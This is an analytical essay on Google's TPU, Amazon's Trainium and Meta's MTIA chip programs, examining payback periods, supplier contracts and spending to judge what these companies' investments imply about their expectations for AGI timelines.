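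### Eight generations

The second generation, in 2017, could train models as well as run them, and Google began renting TPUs to cloud customers the following year. Later generations were faster, and Google linked increasing numbers of chips into single machines. The seventh, Ironwood, came out in 2025. In April 2026 Google split the eighth generation into two designs, the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy* confirms that MediaTek has joined Broadcom as a design partner, as Morningstar had expected.

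Google connects 9,600 of the 8t chips into one system, which performs 121 billion billion 4-bit calculations a second, according to StorageReview. That is about 12,600 trillion per chip, compared with 92 trillion for the first TPU, although the first TPU's 8-bit calculations were harder. Google says the 8i delivers 80 percent more performance per dollar than Ironwood on language-model inference. The same work would then cost 56 percent as much on hardware only a year newer, so the owner of an Ironwood chip has to recover its price quickly.

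Google is also releasing TPUs more quickly. *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* (Peddie, 2026) describes a move from one TPU every two years to two in a single year, and Google's infrastructure chief, Amin Vahdat, expected the pace to increase further. In November, Vahdat announced two more systems in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (2026), making four in a year. S&P Global (2026) puts Alphabet's planned capital spending for 2026 at $195 billion to $205 billion. Even at the high estimate of design costs, four completely new designs would cost about 1.5 percent of that.

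Some outside evidence suggests that the chips are good value. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that Ironwood ran one large open model with up to 50 percent better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300. That figure is the maximum gain, and one model is a narrow test. Google does not publish how many TPUs it makes. Kurian says only that its accelerator business is more than twice the size of the next largest cloud company's.

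### Selling TPUs to other companies

For years, outsiders could use a TPU only by renting time on Google's cloud. In November 2025, *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) reported that Google was selling the hardware itself to several companies. According to MarketBeat's (2026) summary of an April 2026 call, Alphabet told investors that it would sell TPUs to selected customers and expected most of the revenue in 2027. In July, *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) found that Google still kept most of its TPUs for itself.

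By October, Google Cloud's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $30.7 billion and its operating income had tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Haranas (2026), *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*. Kurian counted more than 100 significant TPU customers, though Vahdat wrote "nearly 100" twelve days later. Shan and colleagues name Oracle, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among them, so companies with their own custom chip programs are also buying from Google.

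Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak expects Google's sales of TPU systems to grow from 0.3 gigawatts in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027 and 4.2 gigawatts in 2028. IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies* reports his revenue estimates as $84 billion for 2027 and $108 billion for 2028. At his assumed gross margin of 30 percent, the 2027 sales would yield about $25 billion in gross profit, roughly 35 times the high estimate of the cost of designing one chip.

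Selling a chip also transfers to the buyer the risk that it will lose its value. Suppose a TPU system costs Google 70 to make. Google can sell it for 100, or rent it out for six years and collect 45 a year after running costs. Renting recovers the cost in about 19 months and brings in 270 in total. But if the system became worthless after one year, Google would lose 25 by renting, whereas selling would earn it 30 on delivery. If transformative AI instead doubled the system's earnings after the first year, Google would make a profit of 425 by renting. If Google had sold the system, the buyer would get the extra earnings.

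Google sells some of its TPUs. This is slight evidence that it isn't certain AGI is near and will make chips precious, since a company certain of that might keep every TPU it could. But Google may have a more ordinary reason to sell. S&P Global reports that Alphabet has been renting computing from other cloud companies, at higher cost, because its own capacity is short. If Google lacks buildings and power, customers with their own data centers can use TPUs that it would have nowhere to put.

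Having many customers makes Google less likely to end up with idle chips. When TPUs ran only Google's software for its own purposes, any chips it stopped needing would have had no other use. Now Google can rent them to others, and Shan and colleagues describe work with the developers of PyTorch and vLLM, two widely used AI software packages, that makes switching to TPUs easier. Customers have also made long commitments. Kurian says five-year contracts make up most of the value of Google Cloud's infrastructure business. Alphabet's backlog, which its *FAQs and General Information* defines as customers' contractual commitments not yet booked as revenue, rose from over $460 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $567.7 billion in the third. Google Cloud accounts for most of the backlog, which covers much more than TPUs.

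Google still bears some of the risk. Alphabet has promised up to $98.5 billion in backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). If the tenants of those data centers stop paying, Google may have to pay instead. The backlog also includes a $16.8 billion contract with Crux AI, a joint venture that Google partly owns. Several of the largest TPU customers are AI developers whose own revenue depends on AI continuing to improve, so they would be most likely to default just when demand for TPUs was falling. Google's guarantees are therefore a bet that AI will do well, but they would make equal sense to someone expecting AGI in 2028 and to someone expecting steady growth until 2040.

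### How quickly a TPU pays back

In September 2026 Kurian gave the only payback figures Google has attached to its chips. He said that AI servers as a whole pay back their cost in less than two years, and that Google's own chips take half as long as GPUs (Haranas 2026, *Google Cloud CEO*). Liu (2026), in *Google TPU pays back investment in 1 year*, took the remark to mean that TPUs pay back in under a year, half of the overall figure. Kurian's words as Haranas quotes them point to a longer period, because they compare TPUs with GPUs rather than with AI servers as a whole. If Google spent equally on both kinds of chip and the overall figure were exactly two years, GPUs would take three years and TPUs a year and a half.

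Kurian sells these chips and didn't explain which costs the figures include. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the chips could be worth buying even if transformative AI were expected very soon. A server with a two-year payback period would be worth buying if the median date for transformative AI were 1.9 years away. For a TPU that pays back in a year and a half, the median date could be about 15 months away. These estimates assume that a server lasts six years, as in Alphabet's accounts, that the discount rate is 10 percent, and that transformative AI makes the server worthless (k = 0 in the formula above).

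Servers make up about 60 percent of Alphabet's planned capital spending, and the rest goes to data centers and networks. If the servers' earnings have to pay for those too, each $100 of spending brings in about $30 a year and takes 3.3 years to pay back. With k = 0, the implied horizon rises to just under six years. This overstates the horizon because it assumes that the buildings are worth nothing after six years even if transformative AI never comes. Still, the result conflicts with a forecast of AGI in two or three years if AGI would make the equipment worthless. If the equipment kept half its earning power, the implied horizon would fall to about two years and the conflict would disappear.

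Alphabet as a whole is spending more cash than it brings in. In the third quarter of 2026, its capital spending was $51.4 billion, or 121 percent of the cash from its operations, and its free cash flow was minus $9.1 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes that quarter. A company can be in this position even if every server earns back its cost in two years, because it pays for servers before they earn money and buys more of them each quarter. The shortfall does mean that Google is relying on future demand, and not only past profits, to justify its spending.

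### The agreement with Broadcom

On April 6, 2026, Broadcom disclosed two agreements with Google in a filing to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Under a "Long Term Agreement," Broadcom will develop and supply Google's future generations of TPUs. Under a "Supply Assurance Agreement," it will supply networking and other components for Google's next AI racks "through up to 2031." Reuters' *Broadcom signs long-term deal to develop Google's custom AI chips* (2026) applied that end date to both agreements. Broadcom's *Form 8-K* (2026) is ambiguous, because the date comes at the end of a long sentence and could apply only to the components. "Up to" makes 2031 the latest possible end, so any agreement the date covers would last at most five years and nine months from the filing.

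Broadcom has undertaken to develop and supply chips, but it did not publish the contracts or disclose volumes, prices or minimum purchases. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many chips Google must buy, or what Google would owe if it stopped buying. MediaTek's role in the eighth generation shows that Google can still give work to other suppliers. In the same filing, Broadcom said Anthropic's use of about 3.5 gigawatts of TPU computing from 2027 depends on Anthropic's "continued commercial success."

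Alphabet's quarterly report gives a better idea of what the company is obliged to buy. Rijo's summary of it puts purchase commitments at $924.4 billion, more than four years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. The table lists these commitments alongside the plans and forecasts that people often quote with them.

| Item | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Google's purchases of TPUs from Broadcom | Undisclosed | Agreement signed; any minimum unknown |
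| Alphabet's purchase commitments, including chips, servers, electricity and video rights | $924.4 billion | Contractual; TPU share unknown |
| Alphabet's data center and energy leases that have not started | $130.5 billion | Contractual |
| Alphabet's backstops and guarantees | $98.5 billion | Payable only if others default |
| Alphabet's capital spending in 2026 | $195–205 billion | Company guidance |
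| Google's TPU system sales in 2027 | $84 billion | Nowak's forecast |
| Broadcom's AI chip shipments over two years | $350 billion | Forecast by Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, for all large customers |

Tan's forecast is the closest Broadcom has come to giving a public figure for demand in 2027 and 2028, but it combines Google's demand with that of OpenAI and the other customers.

### Google's dates for AGI

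Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects AGI in two to three years. He told the Wall Street Journal in October 2026, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, takes this to mean roughly 2028 or 2029. Hassabis sets a high bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

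Hassabis's AGI forecast changed during the year. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reports in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that in April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five years. Kanchwala warns that other outlets quote different earlier figures, so the size of the change is uncertain.

Other Google leaders have given less specific or less recent forecasts. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, told the podcaster Lex Fridman in June 2025 that he expected AGI slightly after 2030. A month earlier, on stage with Hassabis, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had guessed that it would arrive before 2030. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) explained Alphabet's spending to investors by citing growth in search and strong demand for AI in the cloud. Pichai has more say over Alphabet's budget than Hassabis, so his later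 date is arguably the better one to compare with the spending, though he gave it well over a year ago.

None of these dates can have influenced the decision to build the first TPU. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder now at Google, was predicting human-level AI for around 2028 as early as 2011. But Google bought DeepMind only in January 2014, after it had started the chip project in response to the voice-search projection. Google would have had the same reason to build the chip if it had expected no AGI for a century.

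Google's 2026 decisions reveal little about when it expects AGI, even though it made them while Hassabis was giving dates. A TPU earns back its price in about a year and a half, before the earliest date in Hassabis's range. Demand for computing would also continue after AGI arrives. In June, Hassabis compared AGI to ten industrial revolutions at ten times the speed, a century of change in a decade. Companies would be paying for computing to carry out that change through most of the decade, and a server bought in 2028 would retire around 2034, in the middle of it.

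The length of the Broadcom agreement is only weak evidence that Google expects AGI later than Hassabis says. The agreement may run two or three years past his current dates, but Google signed it in April 2026, when he was saying five years, or April 2031. It hardly outlasts that forecast. Google would also want a long agreement if it expected AGI soon, because chips would be scarce and guaranteed supply would be better than negotiating each year. If 90 percent of companies with long horizons and 80 percent of those with short ones would sign such an agreement, an observer who started at even odds would move to 53 percent in favor of a long horizon.

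The agreement's minimum purchases, if known, could show whether its end date is evidence of what Google expects. If Google had to pay for a fixed number of chips each year until 2031, even if it had no use for them, the agreement would suggest that Google's managers expected TPUs to be valuable for that long. They might still expect AGI in 2028 and think that AGI would need the chips. If the agreement only reserves Broadcom's engineers and a place in its production schedule, leaving would cost Google little, and the end date would be almost no guide to what Google expects.

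## Amazon's Trainium program

Amazon, like Google, designs AI chips for its own data centers and rents them to customers. It expects to spend about $220 billion on capital investments in 2026, slightly more than Alphabet. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, justifies the spending in his 2026 letter to shareholders without giving a date for AGI. Amazon therefore gives some idea of how a sponsor invests when it has not said that it expects AGI soon.

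### From Annapurna to Trainium4

In January 2015 Amazon bought Annapurna Labs, an Israeli chip designer, for a reported $350 million. Before its AI chips came out, Annapurna designed more general hardware for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division. This included Nitro, which handles networking and security for rented servers, and Graviton, a general-purpose processor released in 2018.

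| Chip | Announced | Available to customers |
|---|---|---|
| Inferentia | November 2018 | December 2019 |
| Trainium | December 2020 | October 2022 |
| Inferentia2 | November 2022 | April 2023 |
| Trainium2 | November 2023 | December 2024 |
| Trainium3 | December 2024 | December 2025 |
| Trainium4 | December 2025 | Second half of 2027 (planned) |

Amazon built its Inferentia chips for inference and the first Trainium for training, though customers now use Trainium for both. Trainium2 came 26 months after the first Trainium, and Trainium3 came 12 months after Trainium2. Trainium4 should follow 19 to 24 months after Trainium3.

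Trainium was slow to attract large customers. Amazon had the longest history of custom chips in data centers but was behind in AI "for quite some time," according to *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025). Software was part of the problem. As Chen and Patel (2026) explain in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, the models companies run for users change slowly, whereas researchers training new ones try many designs and need software that can handle all of them. Trainium's software could not, and it is still far less mature than Nvidia's. Trainium2 was fully subscribed by October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary of that month's earnings call. This was ten months after its release, but three years after the first Trainium and almost eleven years after Amazon bought Annapurna.

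EconoTimes' *Amazon Says Trainium4 Could Reach 10x Trainium3 Performance in 2027* (2026) reports that Amazon now expects Trainium4 to have ten times the computing performance of Trainium3, up from a target of six times a year earlier. 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026) attributes much of the improvement to AI agents. AWS had the agents run hundreds of experiments in parallel on the chip's power use. They finished months of work in under a week and made one important circuit 30 percent more energy efficient. If such tools shorten the whole design process, starting a chip will be even weaker evidence of what its sponsor expects several years ahead.

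### What Amazon says the chips earn and save

In April 2026 Amazon told shareholders that its chips business had an annual revenue run rate (recent revenue projected over a full year) of more than $20 billion. Jassy estimated that the figure would be about $50 billion if the business sold the chips it produced that year instead of renting them out. Both figures cover Trainium, Graviton and Nitro combined, and Amazon doesn't publish one for Trainium alone. A few months earlier, Amazon had given a run rate of over $10 billion for Trainium and Graviton without Nitro, so the apparent doubling compares two different groups of products.

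Jassy writes in his letter that Trainium2's price-performance, the work it does per dollar, is about 30 percent better than that of comparable GPUs, and that Trainium3's is another 30 to 40 percent better than Trainium2's. Trainium3 would therefore be 69 to 82 percent better than the GPUs Amazon compared with Trainium2, but Nvidia has since released newer ones. Jassy expects that Trainium, once deployed at scale, will save "tens of billions" of dollars in capital spending each year and add several percentage points to operating margins compared with using other companies' chips for inference.

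Jassy said on the April earnings call that Amazon had over $225 billion in revenue commitments for Trainium, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Customers had taken nearly all of Trainium3 and had already reserved much of Trainium4, which was still about 18 months from broad availability. By October, commitments for Trainium and Graviton had grown more than twentyfold in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (2026). Amazon has not published the contracts, so outsiders can't tell what a customer would owe for cancelling.

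Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips in the year to spring 2026, and more than half were Trainium (Amazon, 2026). It also keeps buying from Nvidia. AWS plans to deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years, according to *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026).

### Measurements from outside

SemiAnalysis has tested Trainium3 by replaying real sessions of AI coding agents on it. In *AWS Challenger*, Chen, Shan and Gao (2026) found that it did more work per dollar than every other accelerator except Nvidia's newest, Vera Rubin. Trainium3's main weakness was the delay before answers began. At peak performance, nine in ten requests got their first output within 4.5 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds on Nvidia's GB300, according to EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026).

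The test isn't fully independent. Amazon submitted the results itself, according to *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* (Faisal, 2026), and Chen and colleagues thank Annapurna's engineers for helping validate their experiments. The test also used only one AI model. Still, it is much better evidence than a company's statement about its own product.

Trainium3 reportedly does up to 2.28 times as much work per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, mostly because it costs less. EconoTimes puts the total cost of owning and running the chips at $1.05 an hour for a Trainium3 and $2.31 for a GB300, a ratio of 2.2. The rest of the advantage comes from a 4 percent lead in work per chip. A price cut by Nvidia would therefore reduce Trainium3's advantage.

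### A rough payback

Amazon has not published a payback period for Trainium, but the figures above allow an estimate for one Trainium3. It needs four assumptions:

1. The chip runs for five years, the lower end of the range in Amazon's accounts, and customers rent it for every hour of that time. At $1.05 an hour, it costs about $46,000 over its life.
2. Amazon pays three quarters of this, or $34,500, at the start for the chip and its share of servers, networking and buildings. The rest is running costs of $0.26 an hour. This split is a guess.
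3. Trainium earns the same operating margin as AWS as a whole, which was 39 percent in the third quarter of 2026, when Amazon (2026) reported operating income of $17.8 billion on AWS sales of $46 billion. The rent would then be $1.71 an hour.
4. The rent stays the same for all five years.

After running costs, the chip brings in $12,700 a year and pays for itself in 2.7 years. The third assumption may be generous. In October Jassy described AI margins as "rapidly improving" (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*), which suggests they are still below average. At a 20 percent margin, payback would take 3.75 years. Falling rents would also lengthen it. Jassy gives a vaguer but similar account, saying that AWS's investments look "quite attractive" a couple of years after they enter service.

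Jassy says Amazon also has to pay six to 24 months before it can charge customers, depending on the component. If the delay is six months for the chip, Amazon gets its money back 3.2 years after spending it. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the implied horizon is then 5.8 years if transformative AI would make the chip worthless, and 2.2 years if the chip would keep half its earning power. The 5.8-year horizon is much longer than the 15 months for a Google TPU, but the difference is poor evidence that TPUs are the better investment, because the TPU figure is based on a seller's remark about payback and the Trainium figure on a reconstruction.

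The design cost is small compared with the savings Jassy forecasts. If Trainium saved $20 billion a year, the minimum for "tens of billions", two weeks of savings would cover even the high estimate of about $725 million for designing a chip. Whether it will save that much depends on how many Trainium3 chips it takes to replace one GB300. On the same assumptions, the upfront cost of a GB300 is about $76,000. If one Trainium3 does the same work, as in the SemiAnalysis test, a million Trainium3 chips save about $41 billion. But AWS says that a server with up to 144 Trainium3 chips matches or exceeds Nvidia systems with 72 GPUs. If Amazon needs two chips to replace each GPU, a million Trainium3 chips save only $3.4 billion. Jassy's forecast is plausible for work like that in the test, but too high if much of Trainium's work needs two chips per GPU.

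### Dependence on a few customers

OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the announced demand for Trainium. OpenAI has committed to about 2 gigawatts of capacity, starting in 2027. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that this is part of a commitment to use $100 billion of AWS services over eight years. Anthropic has committed to up to 5 gigawatts. For comparison, AWS added 3.9 gigawatts of power for all purposes in 2025.

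Losing such a customer would hurt Amazon most if it happened early. Suppose one customer rents 40 percent of the chips in the payback estimate. If it leaves after two years and its chips then stand idle, Amazon recovers its money 3.2 years after deployment instead of 2.7. If it never takes the chips and they stay idle, payback takes 4.5 years, nearly the chips' whole life. In practice Amazon would try to rent them to someone else, perhaps at a lower price. The worse danger, as with Google's customers, is a default when demand for AI is weak everywhere. If all rents were half as high from the start, Amazon would need 6.6 years to recover its money, longer than the chips would last.

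Amazon is doubly exposed to Anthropic because it also owns part of the company. Its profit for the first quarter of 2026 included $16.8 billion of pre-tax gains on that investment. But the contracts let Amazon build with less guesswork. Jassy wrote that Amazon was not investing "on a hunch" and that customers had already committed to a substantial part of the capacity AWS was paying for in 2026.

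Amazon also intends to offer Trainium outside AWS at the end of 2027, 华尔街见闻 reports. To prepare, Jassy moved Annapurna out of AWS in December 2025 into a separate organization under Peter DeSantis, a longtime AWS executive. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) see a large opportunity because competing chip companies charge high markups. As with Google's TPUs, selling the chips would also shift some of the risk to buyers.

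### What Amazon's leaders expect

DeSantis's organization also includes Amazon's AGI group, so the company does use the term. David Luan, who led its AGI lab in San Francisco, defined AGI in 2025 as a model that could help a person do anything they want on a computer. That definition is less demanding than the one Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind uses.

Jassy mostly talks about sales. In October 2026 he forecast that AWS would grow by more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028 and become a trillion-dollar business in five to ten years (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). From its current run rate of $184 billion, that would require growth of 40 percent a year for five years or 18 percent a year for ten. Jassy also expects companies to take another 10 to 20 years to move most of their computing to the cloud. None of this suggests that he expects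 AI to transform the economy by 2030.

Yet his letter also compares AI to electricity, which he says took 40 years to reorganize factories, homes and industries. He writes that AI "may have comparable impact" and seems to be moving ten times faster. Taken literally, that would mean about four years, or until late 2026 if counted from ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Jassy surely didn't mean to predict that date, but he may well expect transformative AI fairly soon, even if he doesn't use the term.

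Millward reports that Amazon has mapped out its capital spending for the next eight to ten quarters and can see demand for its largest deals into 2029. The spending plan covers two to two and a half years, which is no longer than Hassabis's forecast for AGI, so it doesn't settle when Amazon expects transformative AI.

### Amazon and Google compared

| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Date for AGI | Hassabis: two to three years; Pichai: slightly after 2030 | None in Jassy's 2026 letter |
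| Capital spending in 2026 | $195–205 billion | About $220 billion |
| Free cash flow | Minus $9.1 billion in the third quarter | Minus $42.4 billion over 12 months |
| Payback on own chips, from deployment | About 1.5 years, from company remarks | About 2.7 years, estimated |
| Sales of chips to outsiders | Under way | Planned for the end of 2027 |

Amazon's spending also covers warehouse robots and satellites, so the totals aren't strictly comparable. But Amazon and Google invest in much the same way. Both release new chips quickly, spend more cash than they take in, and explain this to investors by citing demand for more computing than they can supply. Such demand would justify a chip program whatever its sponsor thought about AGI, which weakens the claim that Google's program is evidence of a longer horizon than Hassabis admits to.

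Perhaps Google invests like Amazon because the people who set Alphabet's budget ignore Hassabis and privately expect what Jassy seems to expect, a decade or more of steady growth. The similarity between the two companies' programs fits that explanation as well as the simpler one, that both are just meeting demand. Jassy's silence about AGI also doesn't show that he thinks it is far away. And the two decisions aren't independent, since Amazon and Google compete for the same customers, including Anthropic, and neither can easily spend much less than the other. A sponsor that expected AGI soon and refused to buy hardware that would pay for itself in three years would be more informative, but neither company is an example of that.

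## Meta's MTIA and Microsoft's Maia

Meta and Microsoft have had more trouble with their chips than Google has. Both have released chips late, and Meta has abandoned designs, including one meant to train its largest AI models. Both have still gone on to release new chips. Their histories help in judging how far a published roadmap commits a sponsor.

### The chip Meta decided not to use

Meta calls its chips MTIA, for Meta Training and Inference Accelerator. *Explaining MTIA* (Rijo, 2026) describes them as built for the models that rank posts and advertisements on Meta's apps. According to Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*, Meta began work on the first chip in 2020 and planned a full rollout in 2022, but by then the chip had proved less viable and the company decided not to use it widely. Paul and Nellis reported that Meta then started on a more ambitious chip that could both train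 and run models.

In the meantime Meta bought Nvidia GPUs, which use more power, give off more heat and have to sit closer together. DCD reported that the switch forced Meta to redesign its data centers and cancel several projects. The new buildings needed liquid cooling and 24 to 32 times the networking capacity. Abandoning a chip can therefore mean losing money on buildings planned around the wrong hardware, and these may cost far more than the chip's design.

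The program recovered within about two years. Meta began using an MTIA chip for inference in 2024, after what Reuters, quoted by TechPowerUp, called "a wobbly start for years." In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Meta was testing its first in-house training chip. A year later, Meta was using hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips, according to StorageReview.

### Olympus and Phoebe

In 2025 Meta bought Rivos, a chip startup, for more than $2.5 billion, closing the purchase around December. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted the chip work to go faster, according to people quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Meta Is Said to Acquire Chips Startup Rivos to Push AI Effort*, though a Meta spokesperson disputed this. Meta planned to use Rivos's technology in a chip code-named Olympus, which would train its biggest models. Meta had dropped Olympus by February 27, 2026, when *Meta scraps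 advanced AI training chip after design roadblocks* (Çıtak, 2026) described the decision. *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) attributes the decision to a design that was too aggressive and software that was far from ready.

Meta turned to a smaller training chip, Phoebe, which also soon fell behind schedule. The Information's *Meta Bought Rivos to Accelerate Its AI Chip Push. It Isn’t Working* reported in June that Meta had moved Phoebe's tape-out from the first quarter of 2027 to the second. In late July, Ma and colleagues put the tape-out in 2028 and wrote that some people inside Meta thought the company might cancel Phoebe too. Volume production usually follows tape-out by a year, so Phoebe would probably not do much useful work before 2029. Meta has also laid off more than a quarter of the 450 employees who came from Rivos, including some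 of Phoebe's engineers.

These accounts come mostly from unnamed current and former employees, some of whom may resent how Meta treated them. A Meta spokesperson told The Information that the program was "executing strongly" and defended the revisions to its plans, saying that changes in AI models had regularly made them necessary.

### A new chip every six months

Weeks after dropping Olympus, Meta published a roadmap of four chips for 2026 and 2027, all developed with Broadcom. Meta (2026) promised a new chip every six months or less, compared with one to two years for the industry.

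| Chip | Main work | Position by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MTIA 300 | Training ranking and recommendation models | In production since at least March |
| MTIA 400 | Ranking and generative AI | Manufacturing planned from September |
| MTIA 450 | Generative AI inference | In testing; deployment due in early 2027 |
| MTIA 500 | Generative AI inference | Design nearly finished; deployment due later in 2027 |

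The September date comes from an internal memo described in *Meta to put AI chip into production in September* (Paul, Cherney and Nellis, 2026). The chip's code name in the memo is Iris. It is probably the MTIA 400, since the 300 was already in production and the 450 and 500 have other code names in The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026). Engineers tested Iris in six weeks and found no major faults. The 450 and 500 also seem to be close to the dates Meta gave in March, which are listed in Pulse 2.0's *Meta To Deploy Four New MTIA Accelerators Through 2027*.

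Meta could release a chip every six months and still spend much longer designing each one. If each takes two years, four designs are under way at once. Meta shortens the work by building its chips from reusable modules. Constellation Research's *Meta launches new set of AI chips* quotes the company's reason: "AI models are evolving faster than traditional chip development cycles." Meta has to guess what models will need more often than a company that releases a chip every year and a half, but it risks less on each guess. If Meta cancels one chip, the next is only about six months behind.

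MTIA's estimated savings look large enough to pay for a good deal of waste. Duprey (2026), in *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*, reports a major bank's estimate that MTIA could be worth $8.5 billion to Meta in 2027. Four designs at the high estimate of about $725 million each would cost $2.9 billion. Adding the full price of Rivos brings the total to $5.4 billion, which Meta would recover in under eight months at that rate. The estimate assumes that the new chips arrive on time and do the work expected of them, which Meta's record gives some reason to doubt.

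### What Meta has promised Broadcom

In April 2026 Meta and Broadcom expanded their partnership to cover several generations of MTIA. Tan, Broadcom's chief executive, agreed to leave Meta's board and advise Meta on its chips instead. Broadcom says it expects to deploy 3 gigawatts for Meta through the end of 2028.

The binding commitment is smaller than Broadcom's 3 gigawatts. Meta (2026) announced "a commitment that exceeds 1GW" and called it the first phase of a rollout that would reach several gigawatts. The rest of Broadcom's figure, perhaps nearly two thirds, is a forecast. Even the first gigawatt is hard to interpret. Neither company has published the contract, so outsiders don't know the price or what Meta would owe if it cancelled. Bloomberg's *Meta, Broadcom Deepen Ties on Chips; Tan Departs Meta Board* (2026) describes a commitment to develop chips that will provide that much capacity,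 which is weaker than a promise to buy them.

Prices for other AI hardware give a rough idea of what one gigawatt of MTIA would cost Meta. AMD agreed to sell Meta up to $60 billion of AI chips, for as much as 6 gigawatts, or about $10 billion a gigawatt. Under the Morgan Stanley forecast for 2027, Google's complete TPU systems would sell for about $26 billion a gigawatt. At those prices, one gigawatt of MTIA would cost 7 to 18 percent of the $145 billion that Meta may spend on capital investments in 2026. It would supply only about 7 percent of the 14 gigawatts of computing that Meta wants by the end of 2027.

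Meta also has multi-year agreements with Samsung for memory, Sandisk for flash storage and Sumitomo Electric for fiber-optic equipment, according to Paul and colleagues. Meta would need most of these parts whichever accelerators it used, so the contracts are better evidence that it expects to keep building data centers than that it expects to keep designing chips.

### Zuckerberg on being early and being late

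Zuckerberg has linked Meta's spending to when superintelligence, AI that outperforms people, might arrive. "If we end up misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars," he said in September 2025, it would be "very unfortunate" (Fortune, 2025). But he thought building too slowly was the greater risk. If superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had built as though it would take five, he said, the company would be out of position for the most important technology in history.

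He gave investors a fuller version the next month, in Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said some people expected superintelligence in a few years and others in five, seven or more. Meta would build early to be ready for the most optimistic case. If superintelligence took longer, the company would use the spare computing power to improve recommendations and advertising, or sell it to outsiders. In the worst case, Meta would have built a couple of years too early, and would take some loss and depreciation and slow construction until it needed the capacity.

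This is a decision rule and not a forecast. Let p be the probability that superintelligence comes early, O the loss from having built too much if it comes late, and U the loss from having built too little if it comes early. Building fast is the better choice when:

p > O ÷ (O + U)

Suppose, for illustration, that being late would cost Meta $1 trillion and overbuilding would lose the full $200 billion. Meta should then build fast if p is above 17 percent. But Zuckerberg expects to use the equipment eventually, so the loss would be smaller. Servers that cost $200 billion and last 5.5 years, as most do in Meta's accounts, would lose about $73 billion of book value in two idle years. That lowers the threshold to 7 percent. If advertising could profitably use half of the servers during those years, the threshold would be 3.5 percent.

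Zuckerberg could therefore believe there is a 90% chance that superintelligence will arrive late and still spend as he does. The calculation understates the loss from building too early, because it leaves out the value that idle servers lose as newer and better ones appear. U is also a guess that nobody can check, so a chief executive who wanted to build could always choose a value large enough to justify building.

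Overbuilding has also become harder for Meta to afford. Between September 2025 and June 2026, its debt rose from $28.8 billion to $83.7 billion. Its quarterly free cash flow fell from $10.6 billion to $784 million, according to Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026). On that call, the chief financial officer, Susan Li, said, "We believe near term capacity is more valuable than long term capacity." She said Meta was trying to maximize its capacity in 2026 and 2027. For 2028 and later, it would prepare buildings and networks but wait to decide on servers, because usage was harder to predict that far ahead.

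### Whether the chips fit the argument

Li's plan fits Zuckerberg's argument well, because Meta is hurrying to install hardware in the years when he thinks superintelligence could first be possible, while keeping its options open afterwards. A roadmap that runs only to the end of 2027 also fits his argument.

The chips themselves have less to do with superintelligence. Meta first designed MTIA to rank posts and ads, and *MTIA 300* (Krishnamurthy and Bland, 2026) still describes that chip as optimized for training ranking and recommendation models. Advertising brought in 98 percent of Meta's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 ($59.4 billion of $60.8 billion), and such chips would pay for themselves through advertising even if superintelligence never came. The newer chips are for generative AI, but they also serve products that Meta already offers.

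Meta gets its hardware for training the largest models mainly from others. In the month the Olympus news came out, it made large deals with AMD and Nvidia, and Reuters' *Meta to Spend Billions to Rent Google AI Chips* (2026) relayed a report of a multi-year deal to rent TPUs for developing new models. These deals would make sense whether Meta expected superintelligence by September 2028, three years after Zuckerberg's first remark, or in 2040. If it expected the earlier date, a chip arriving in 2029 would be too late, but even a company expecting the later date would drop a chip that didn't work and buy a better one.

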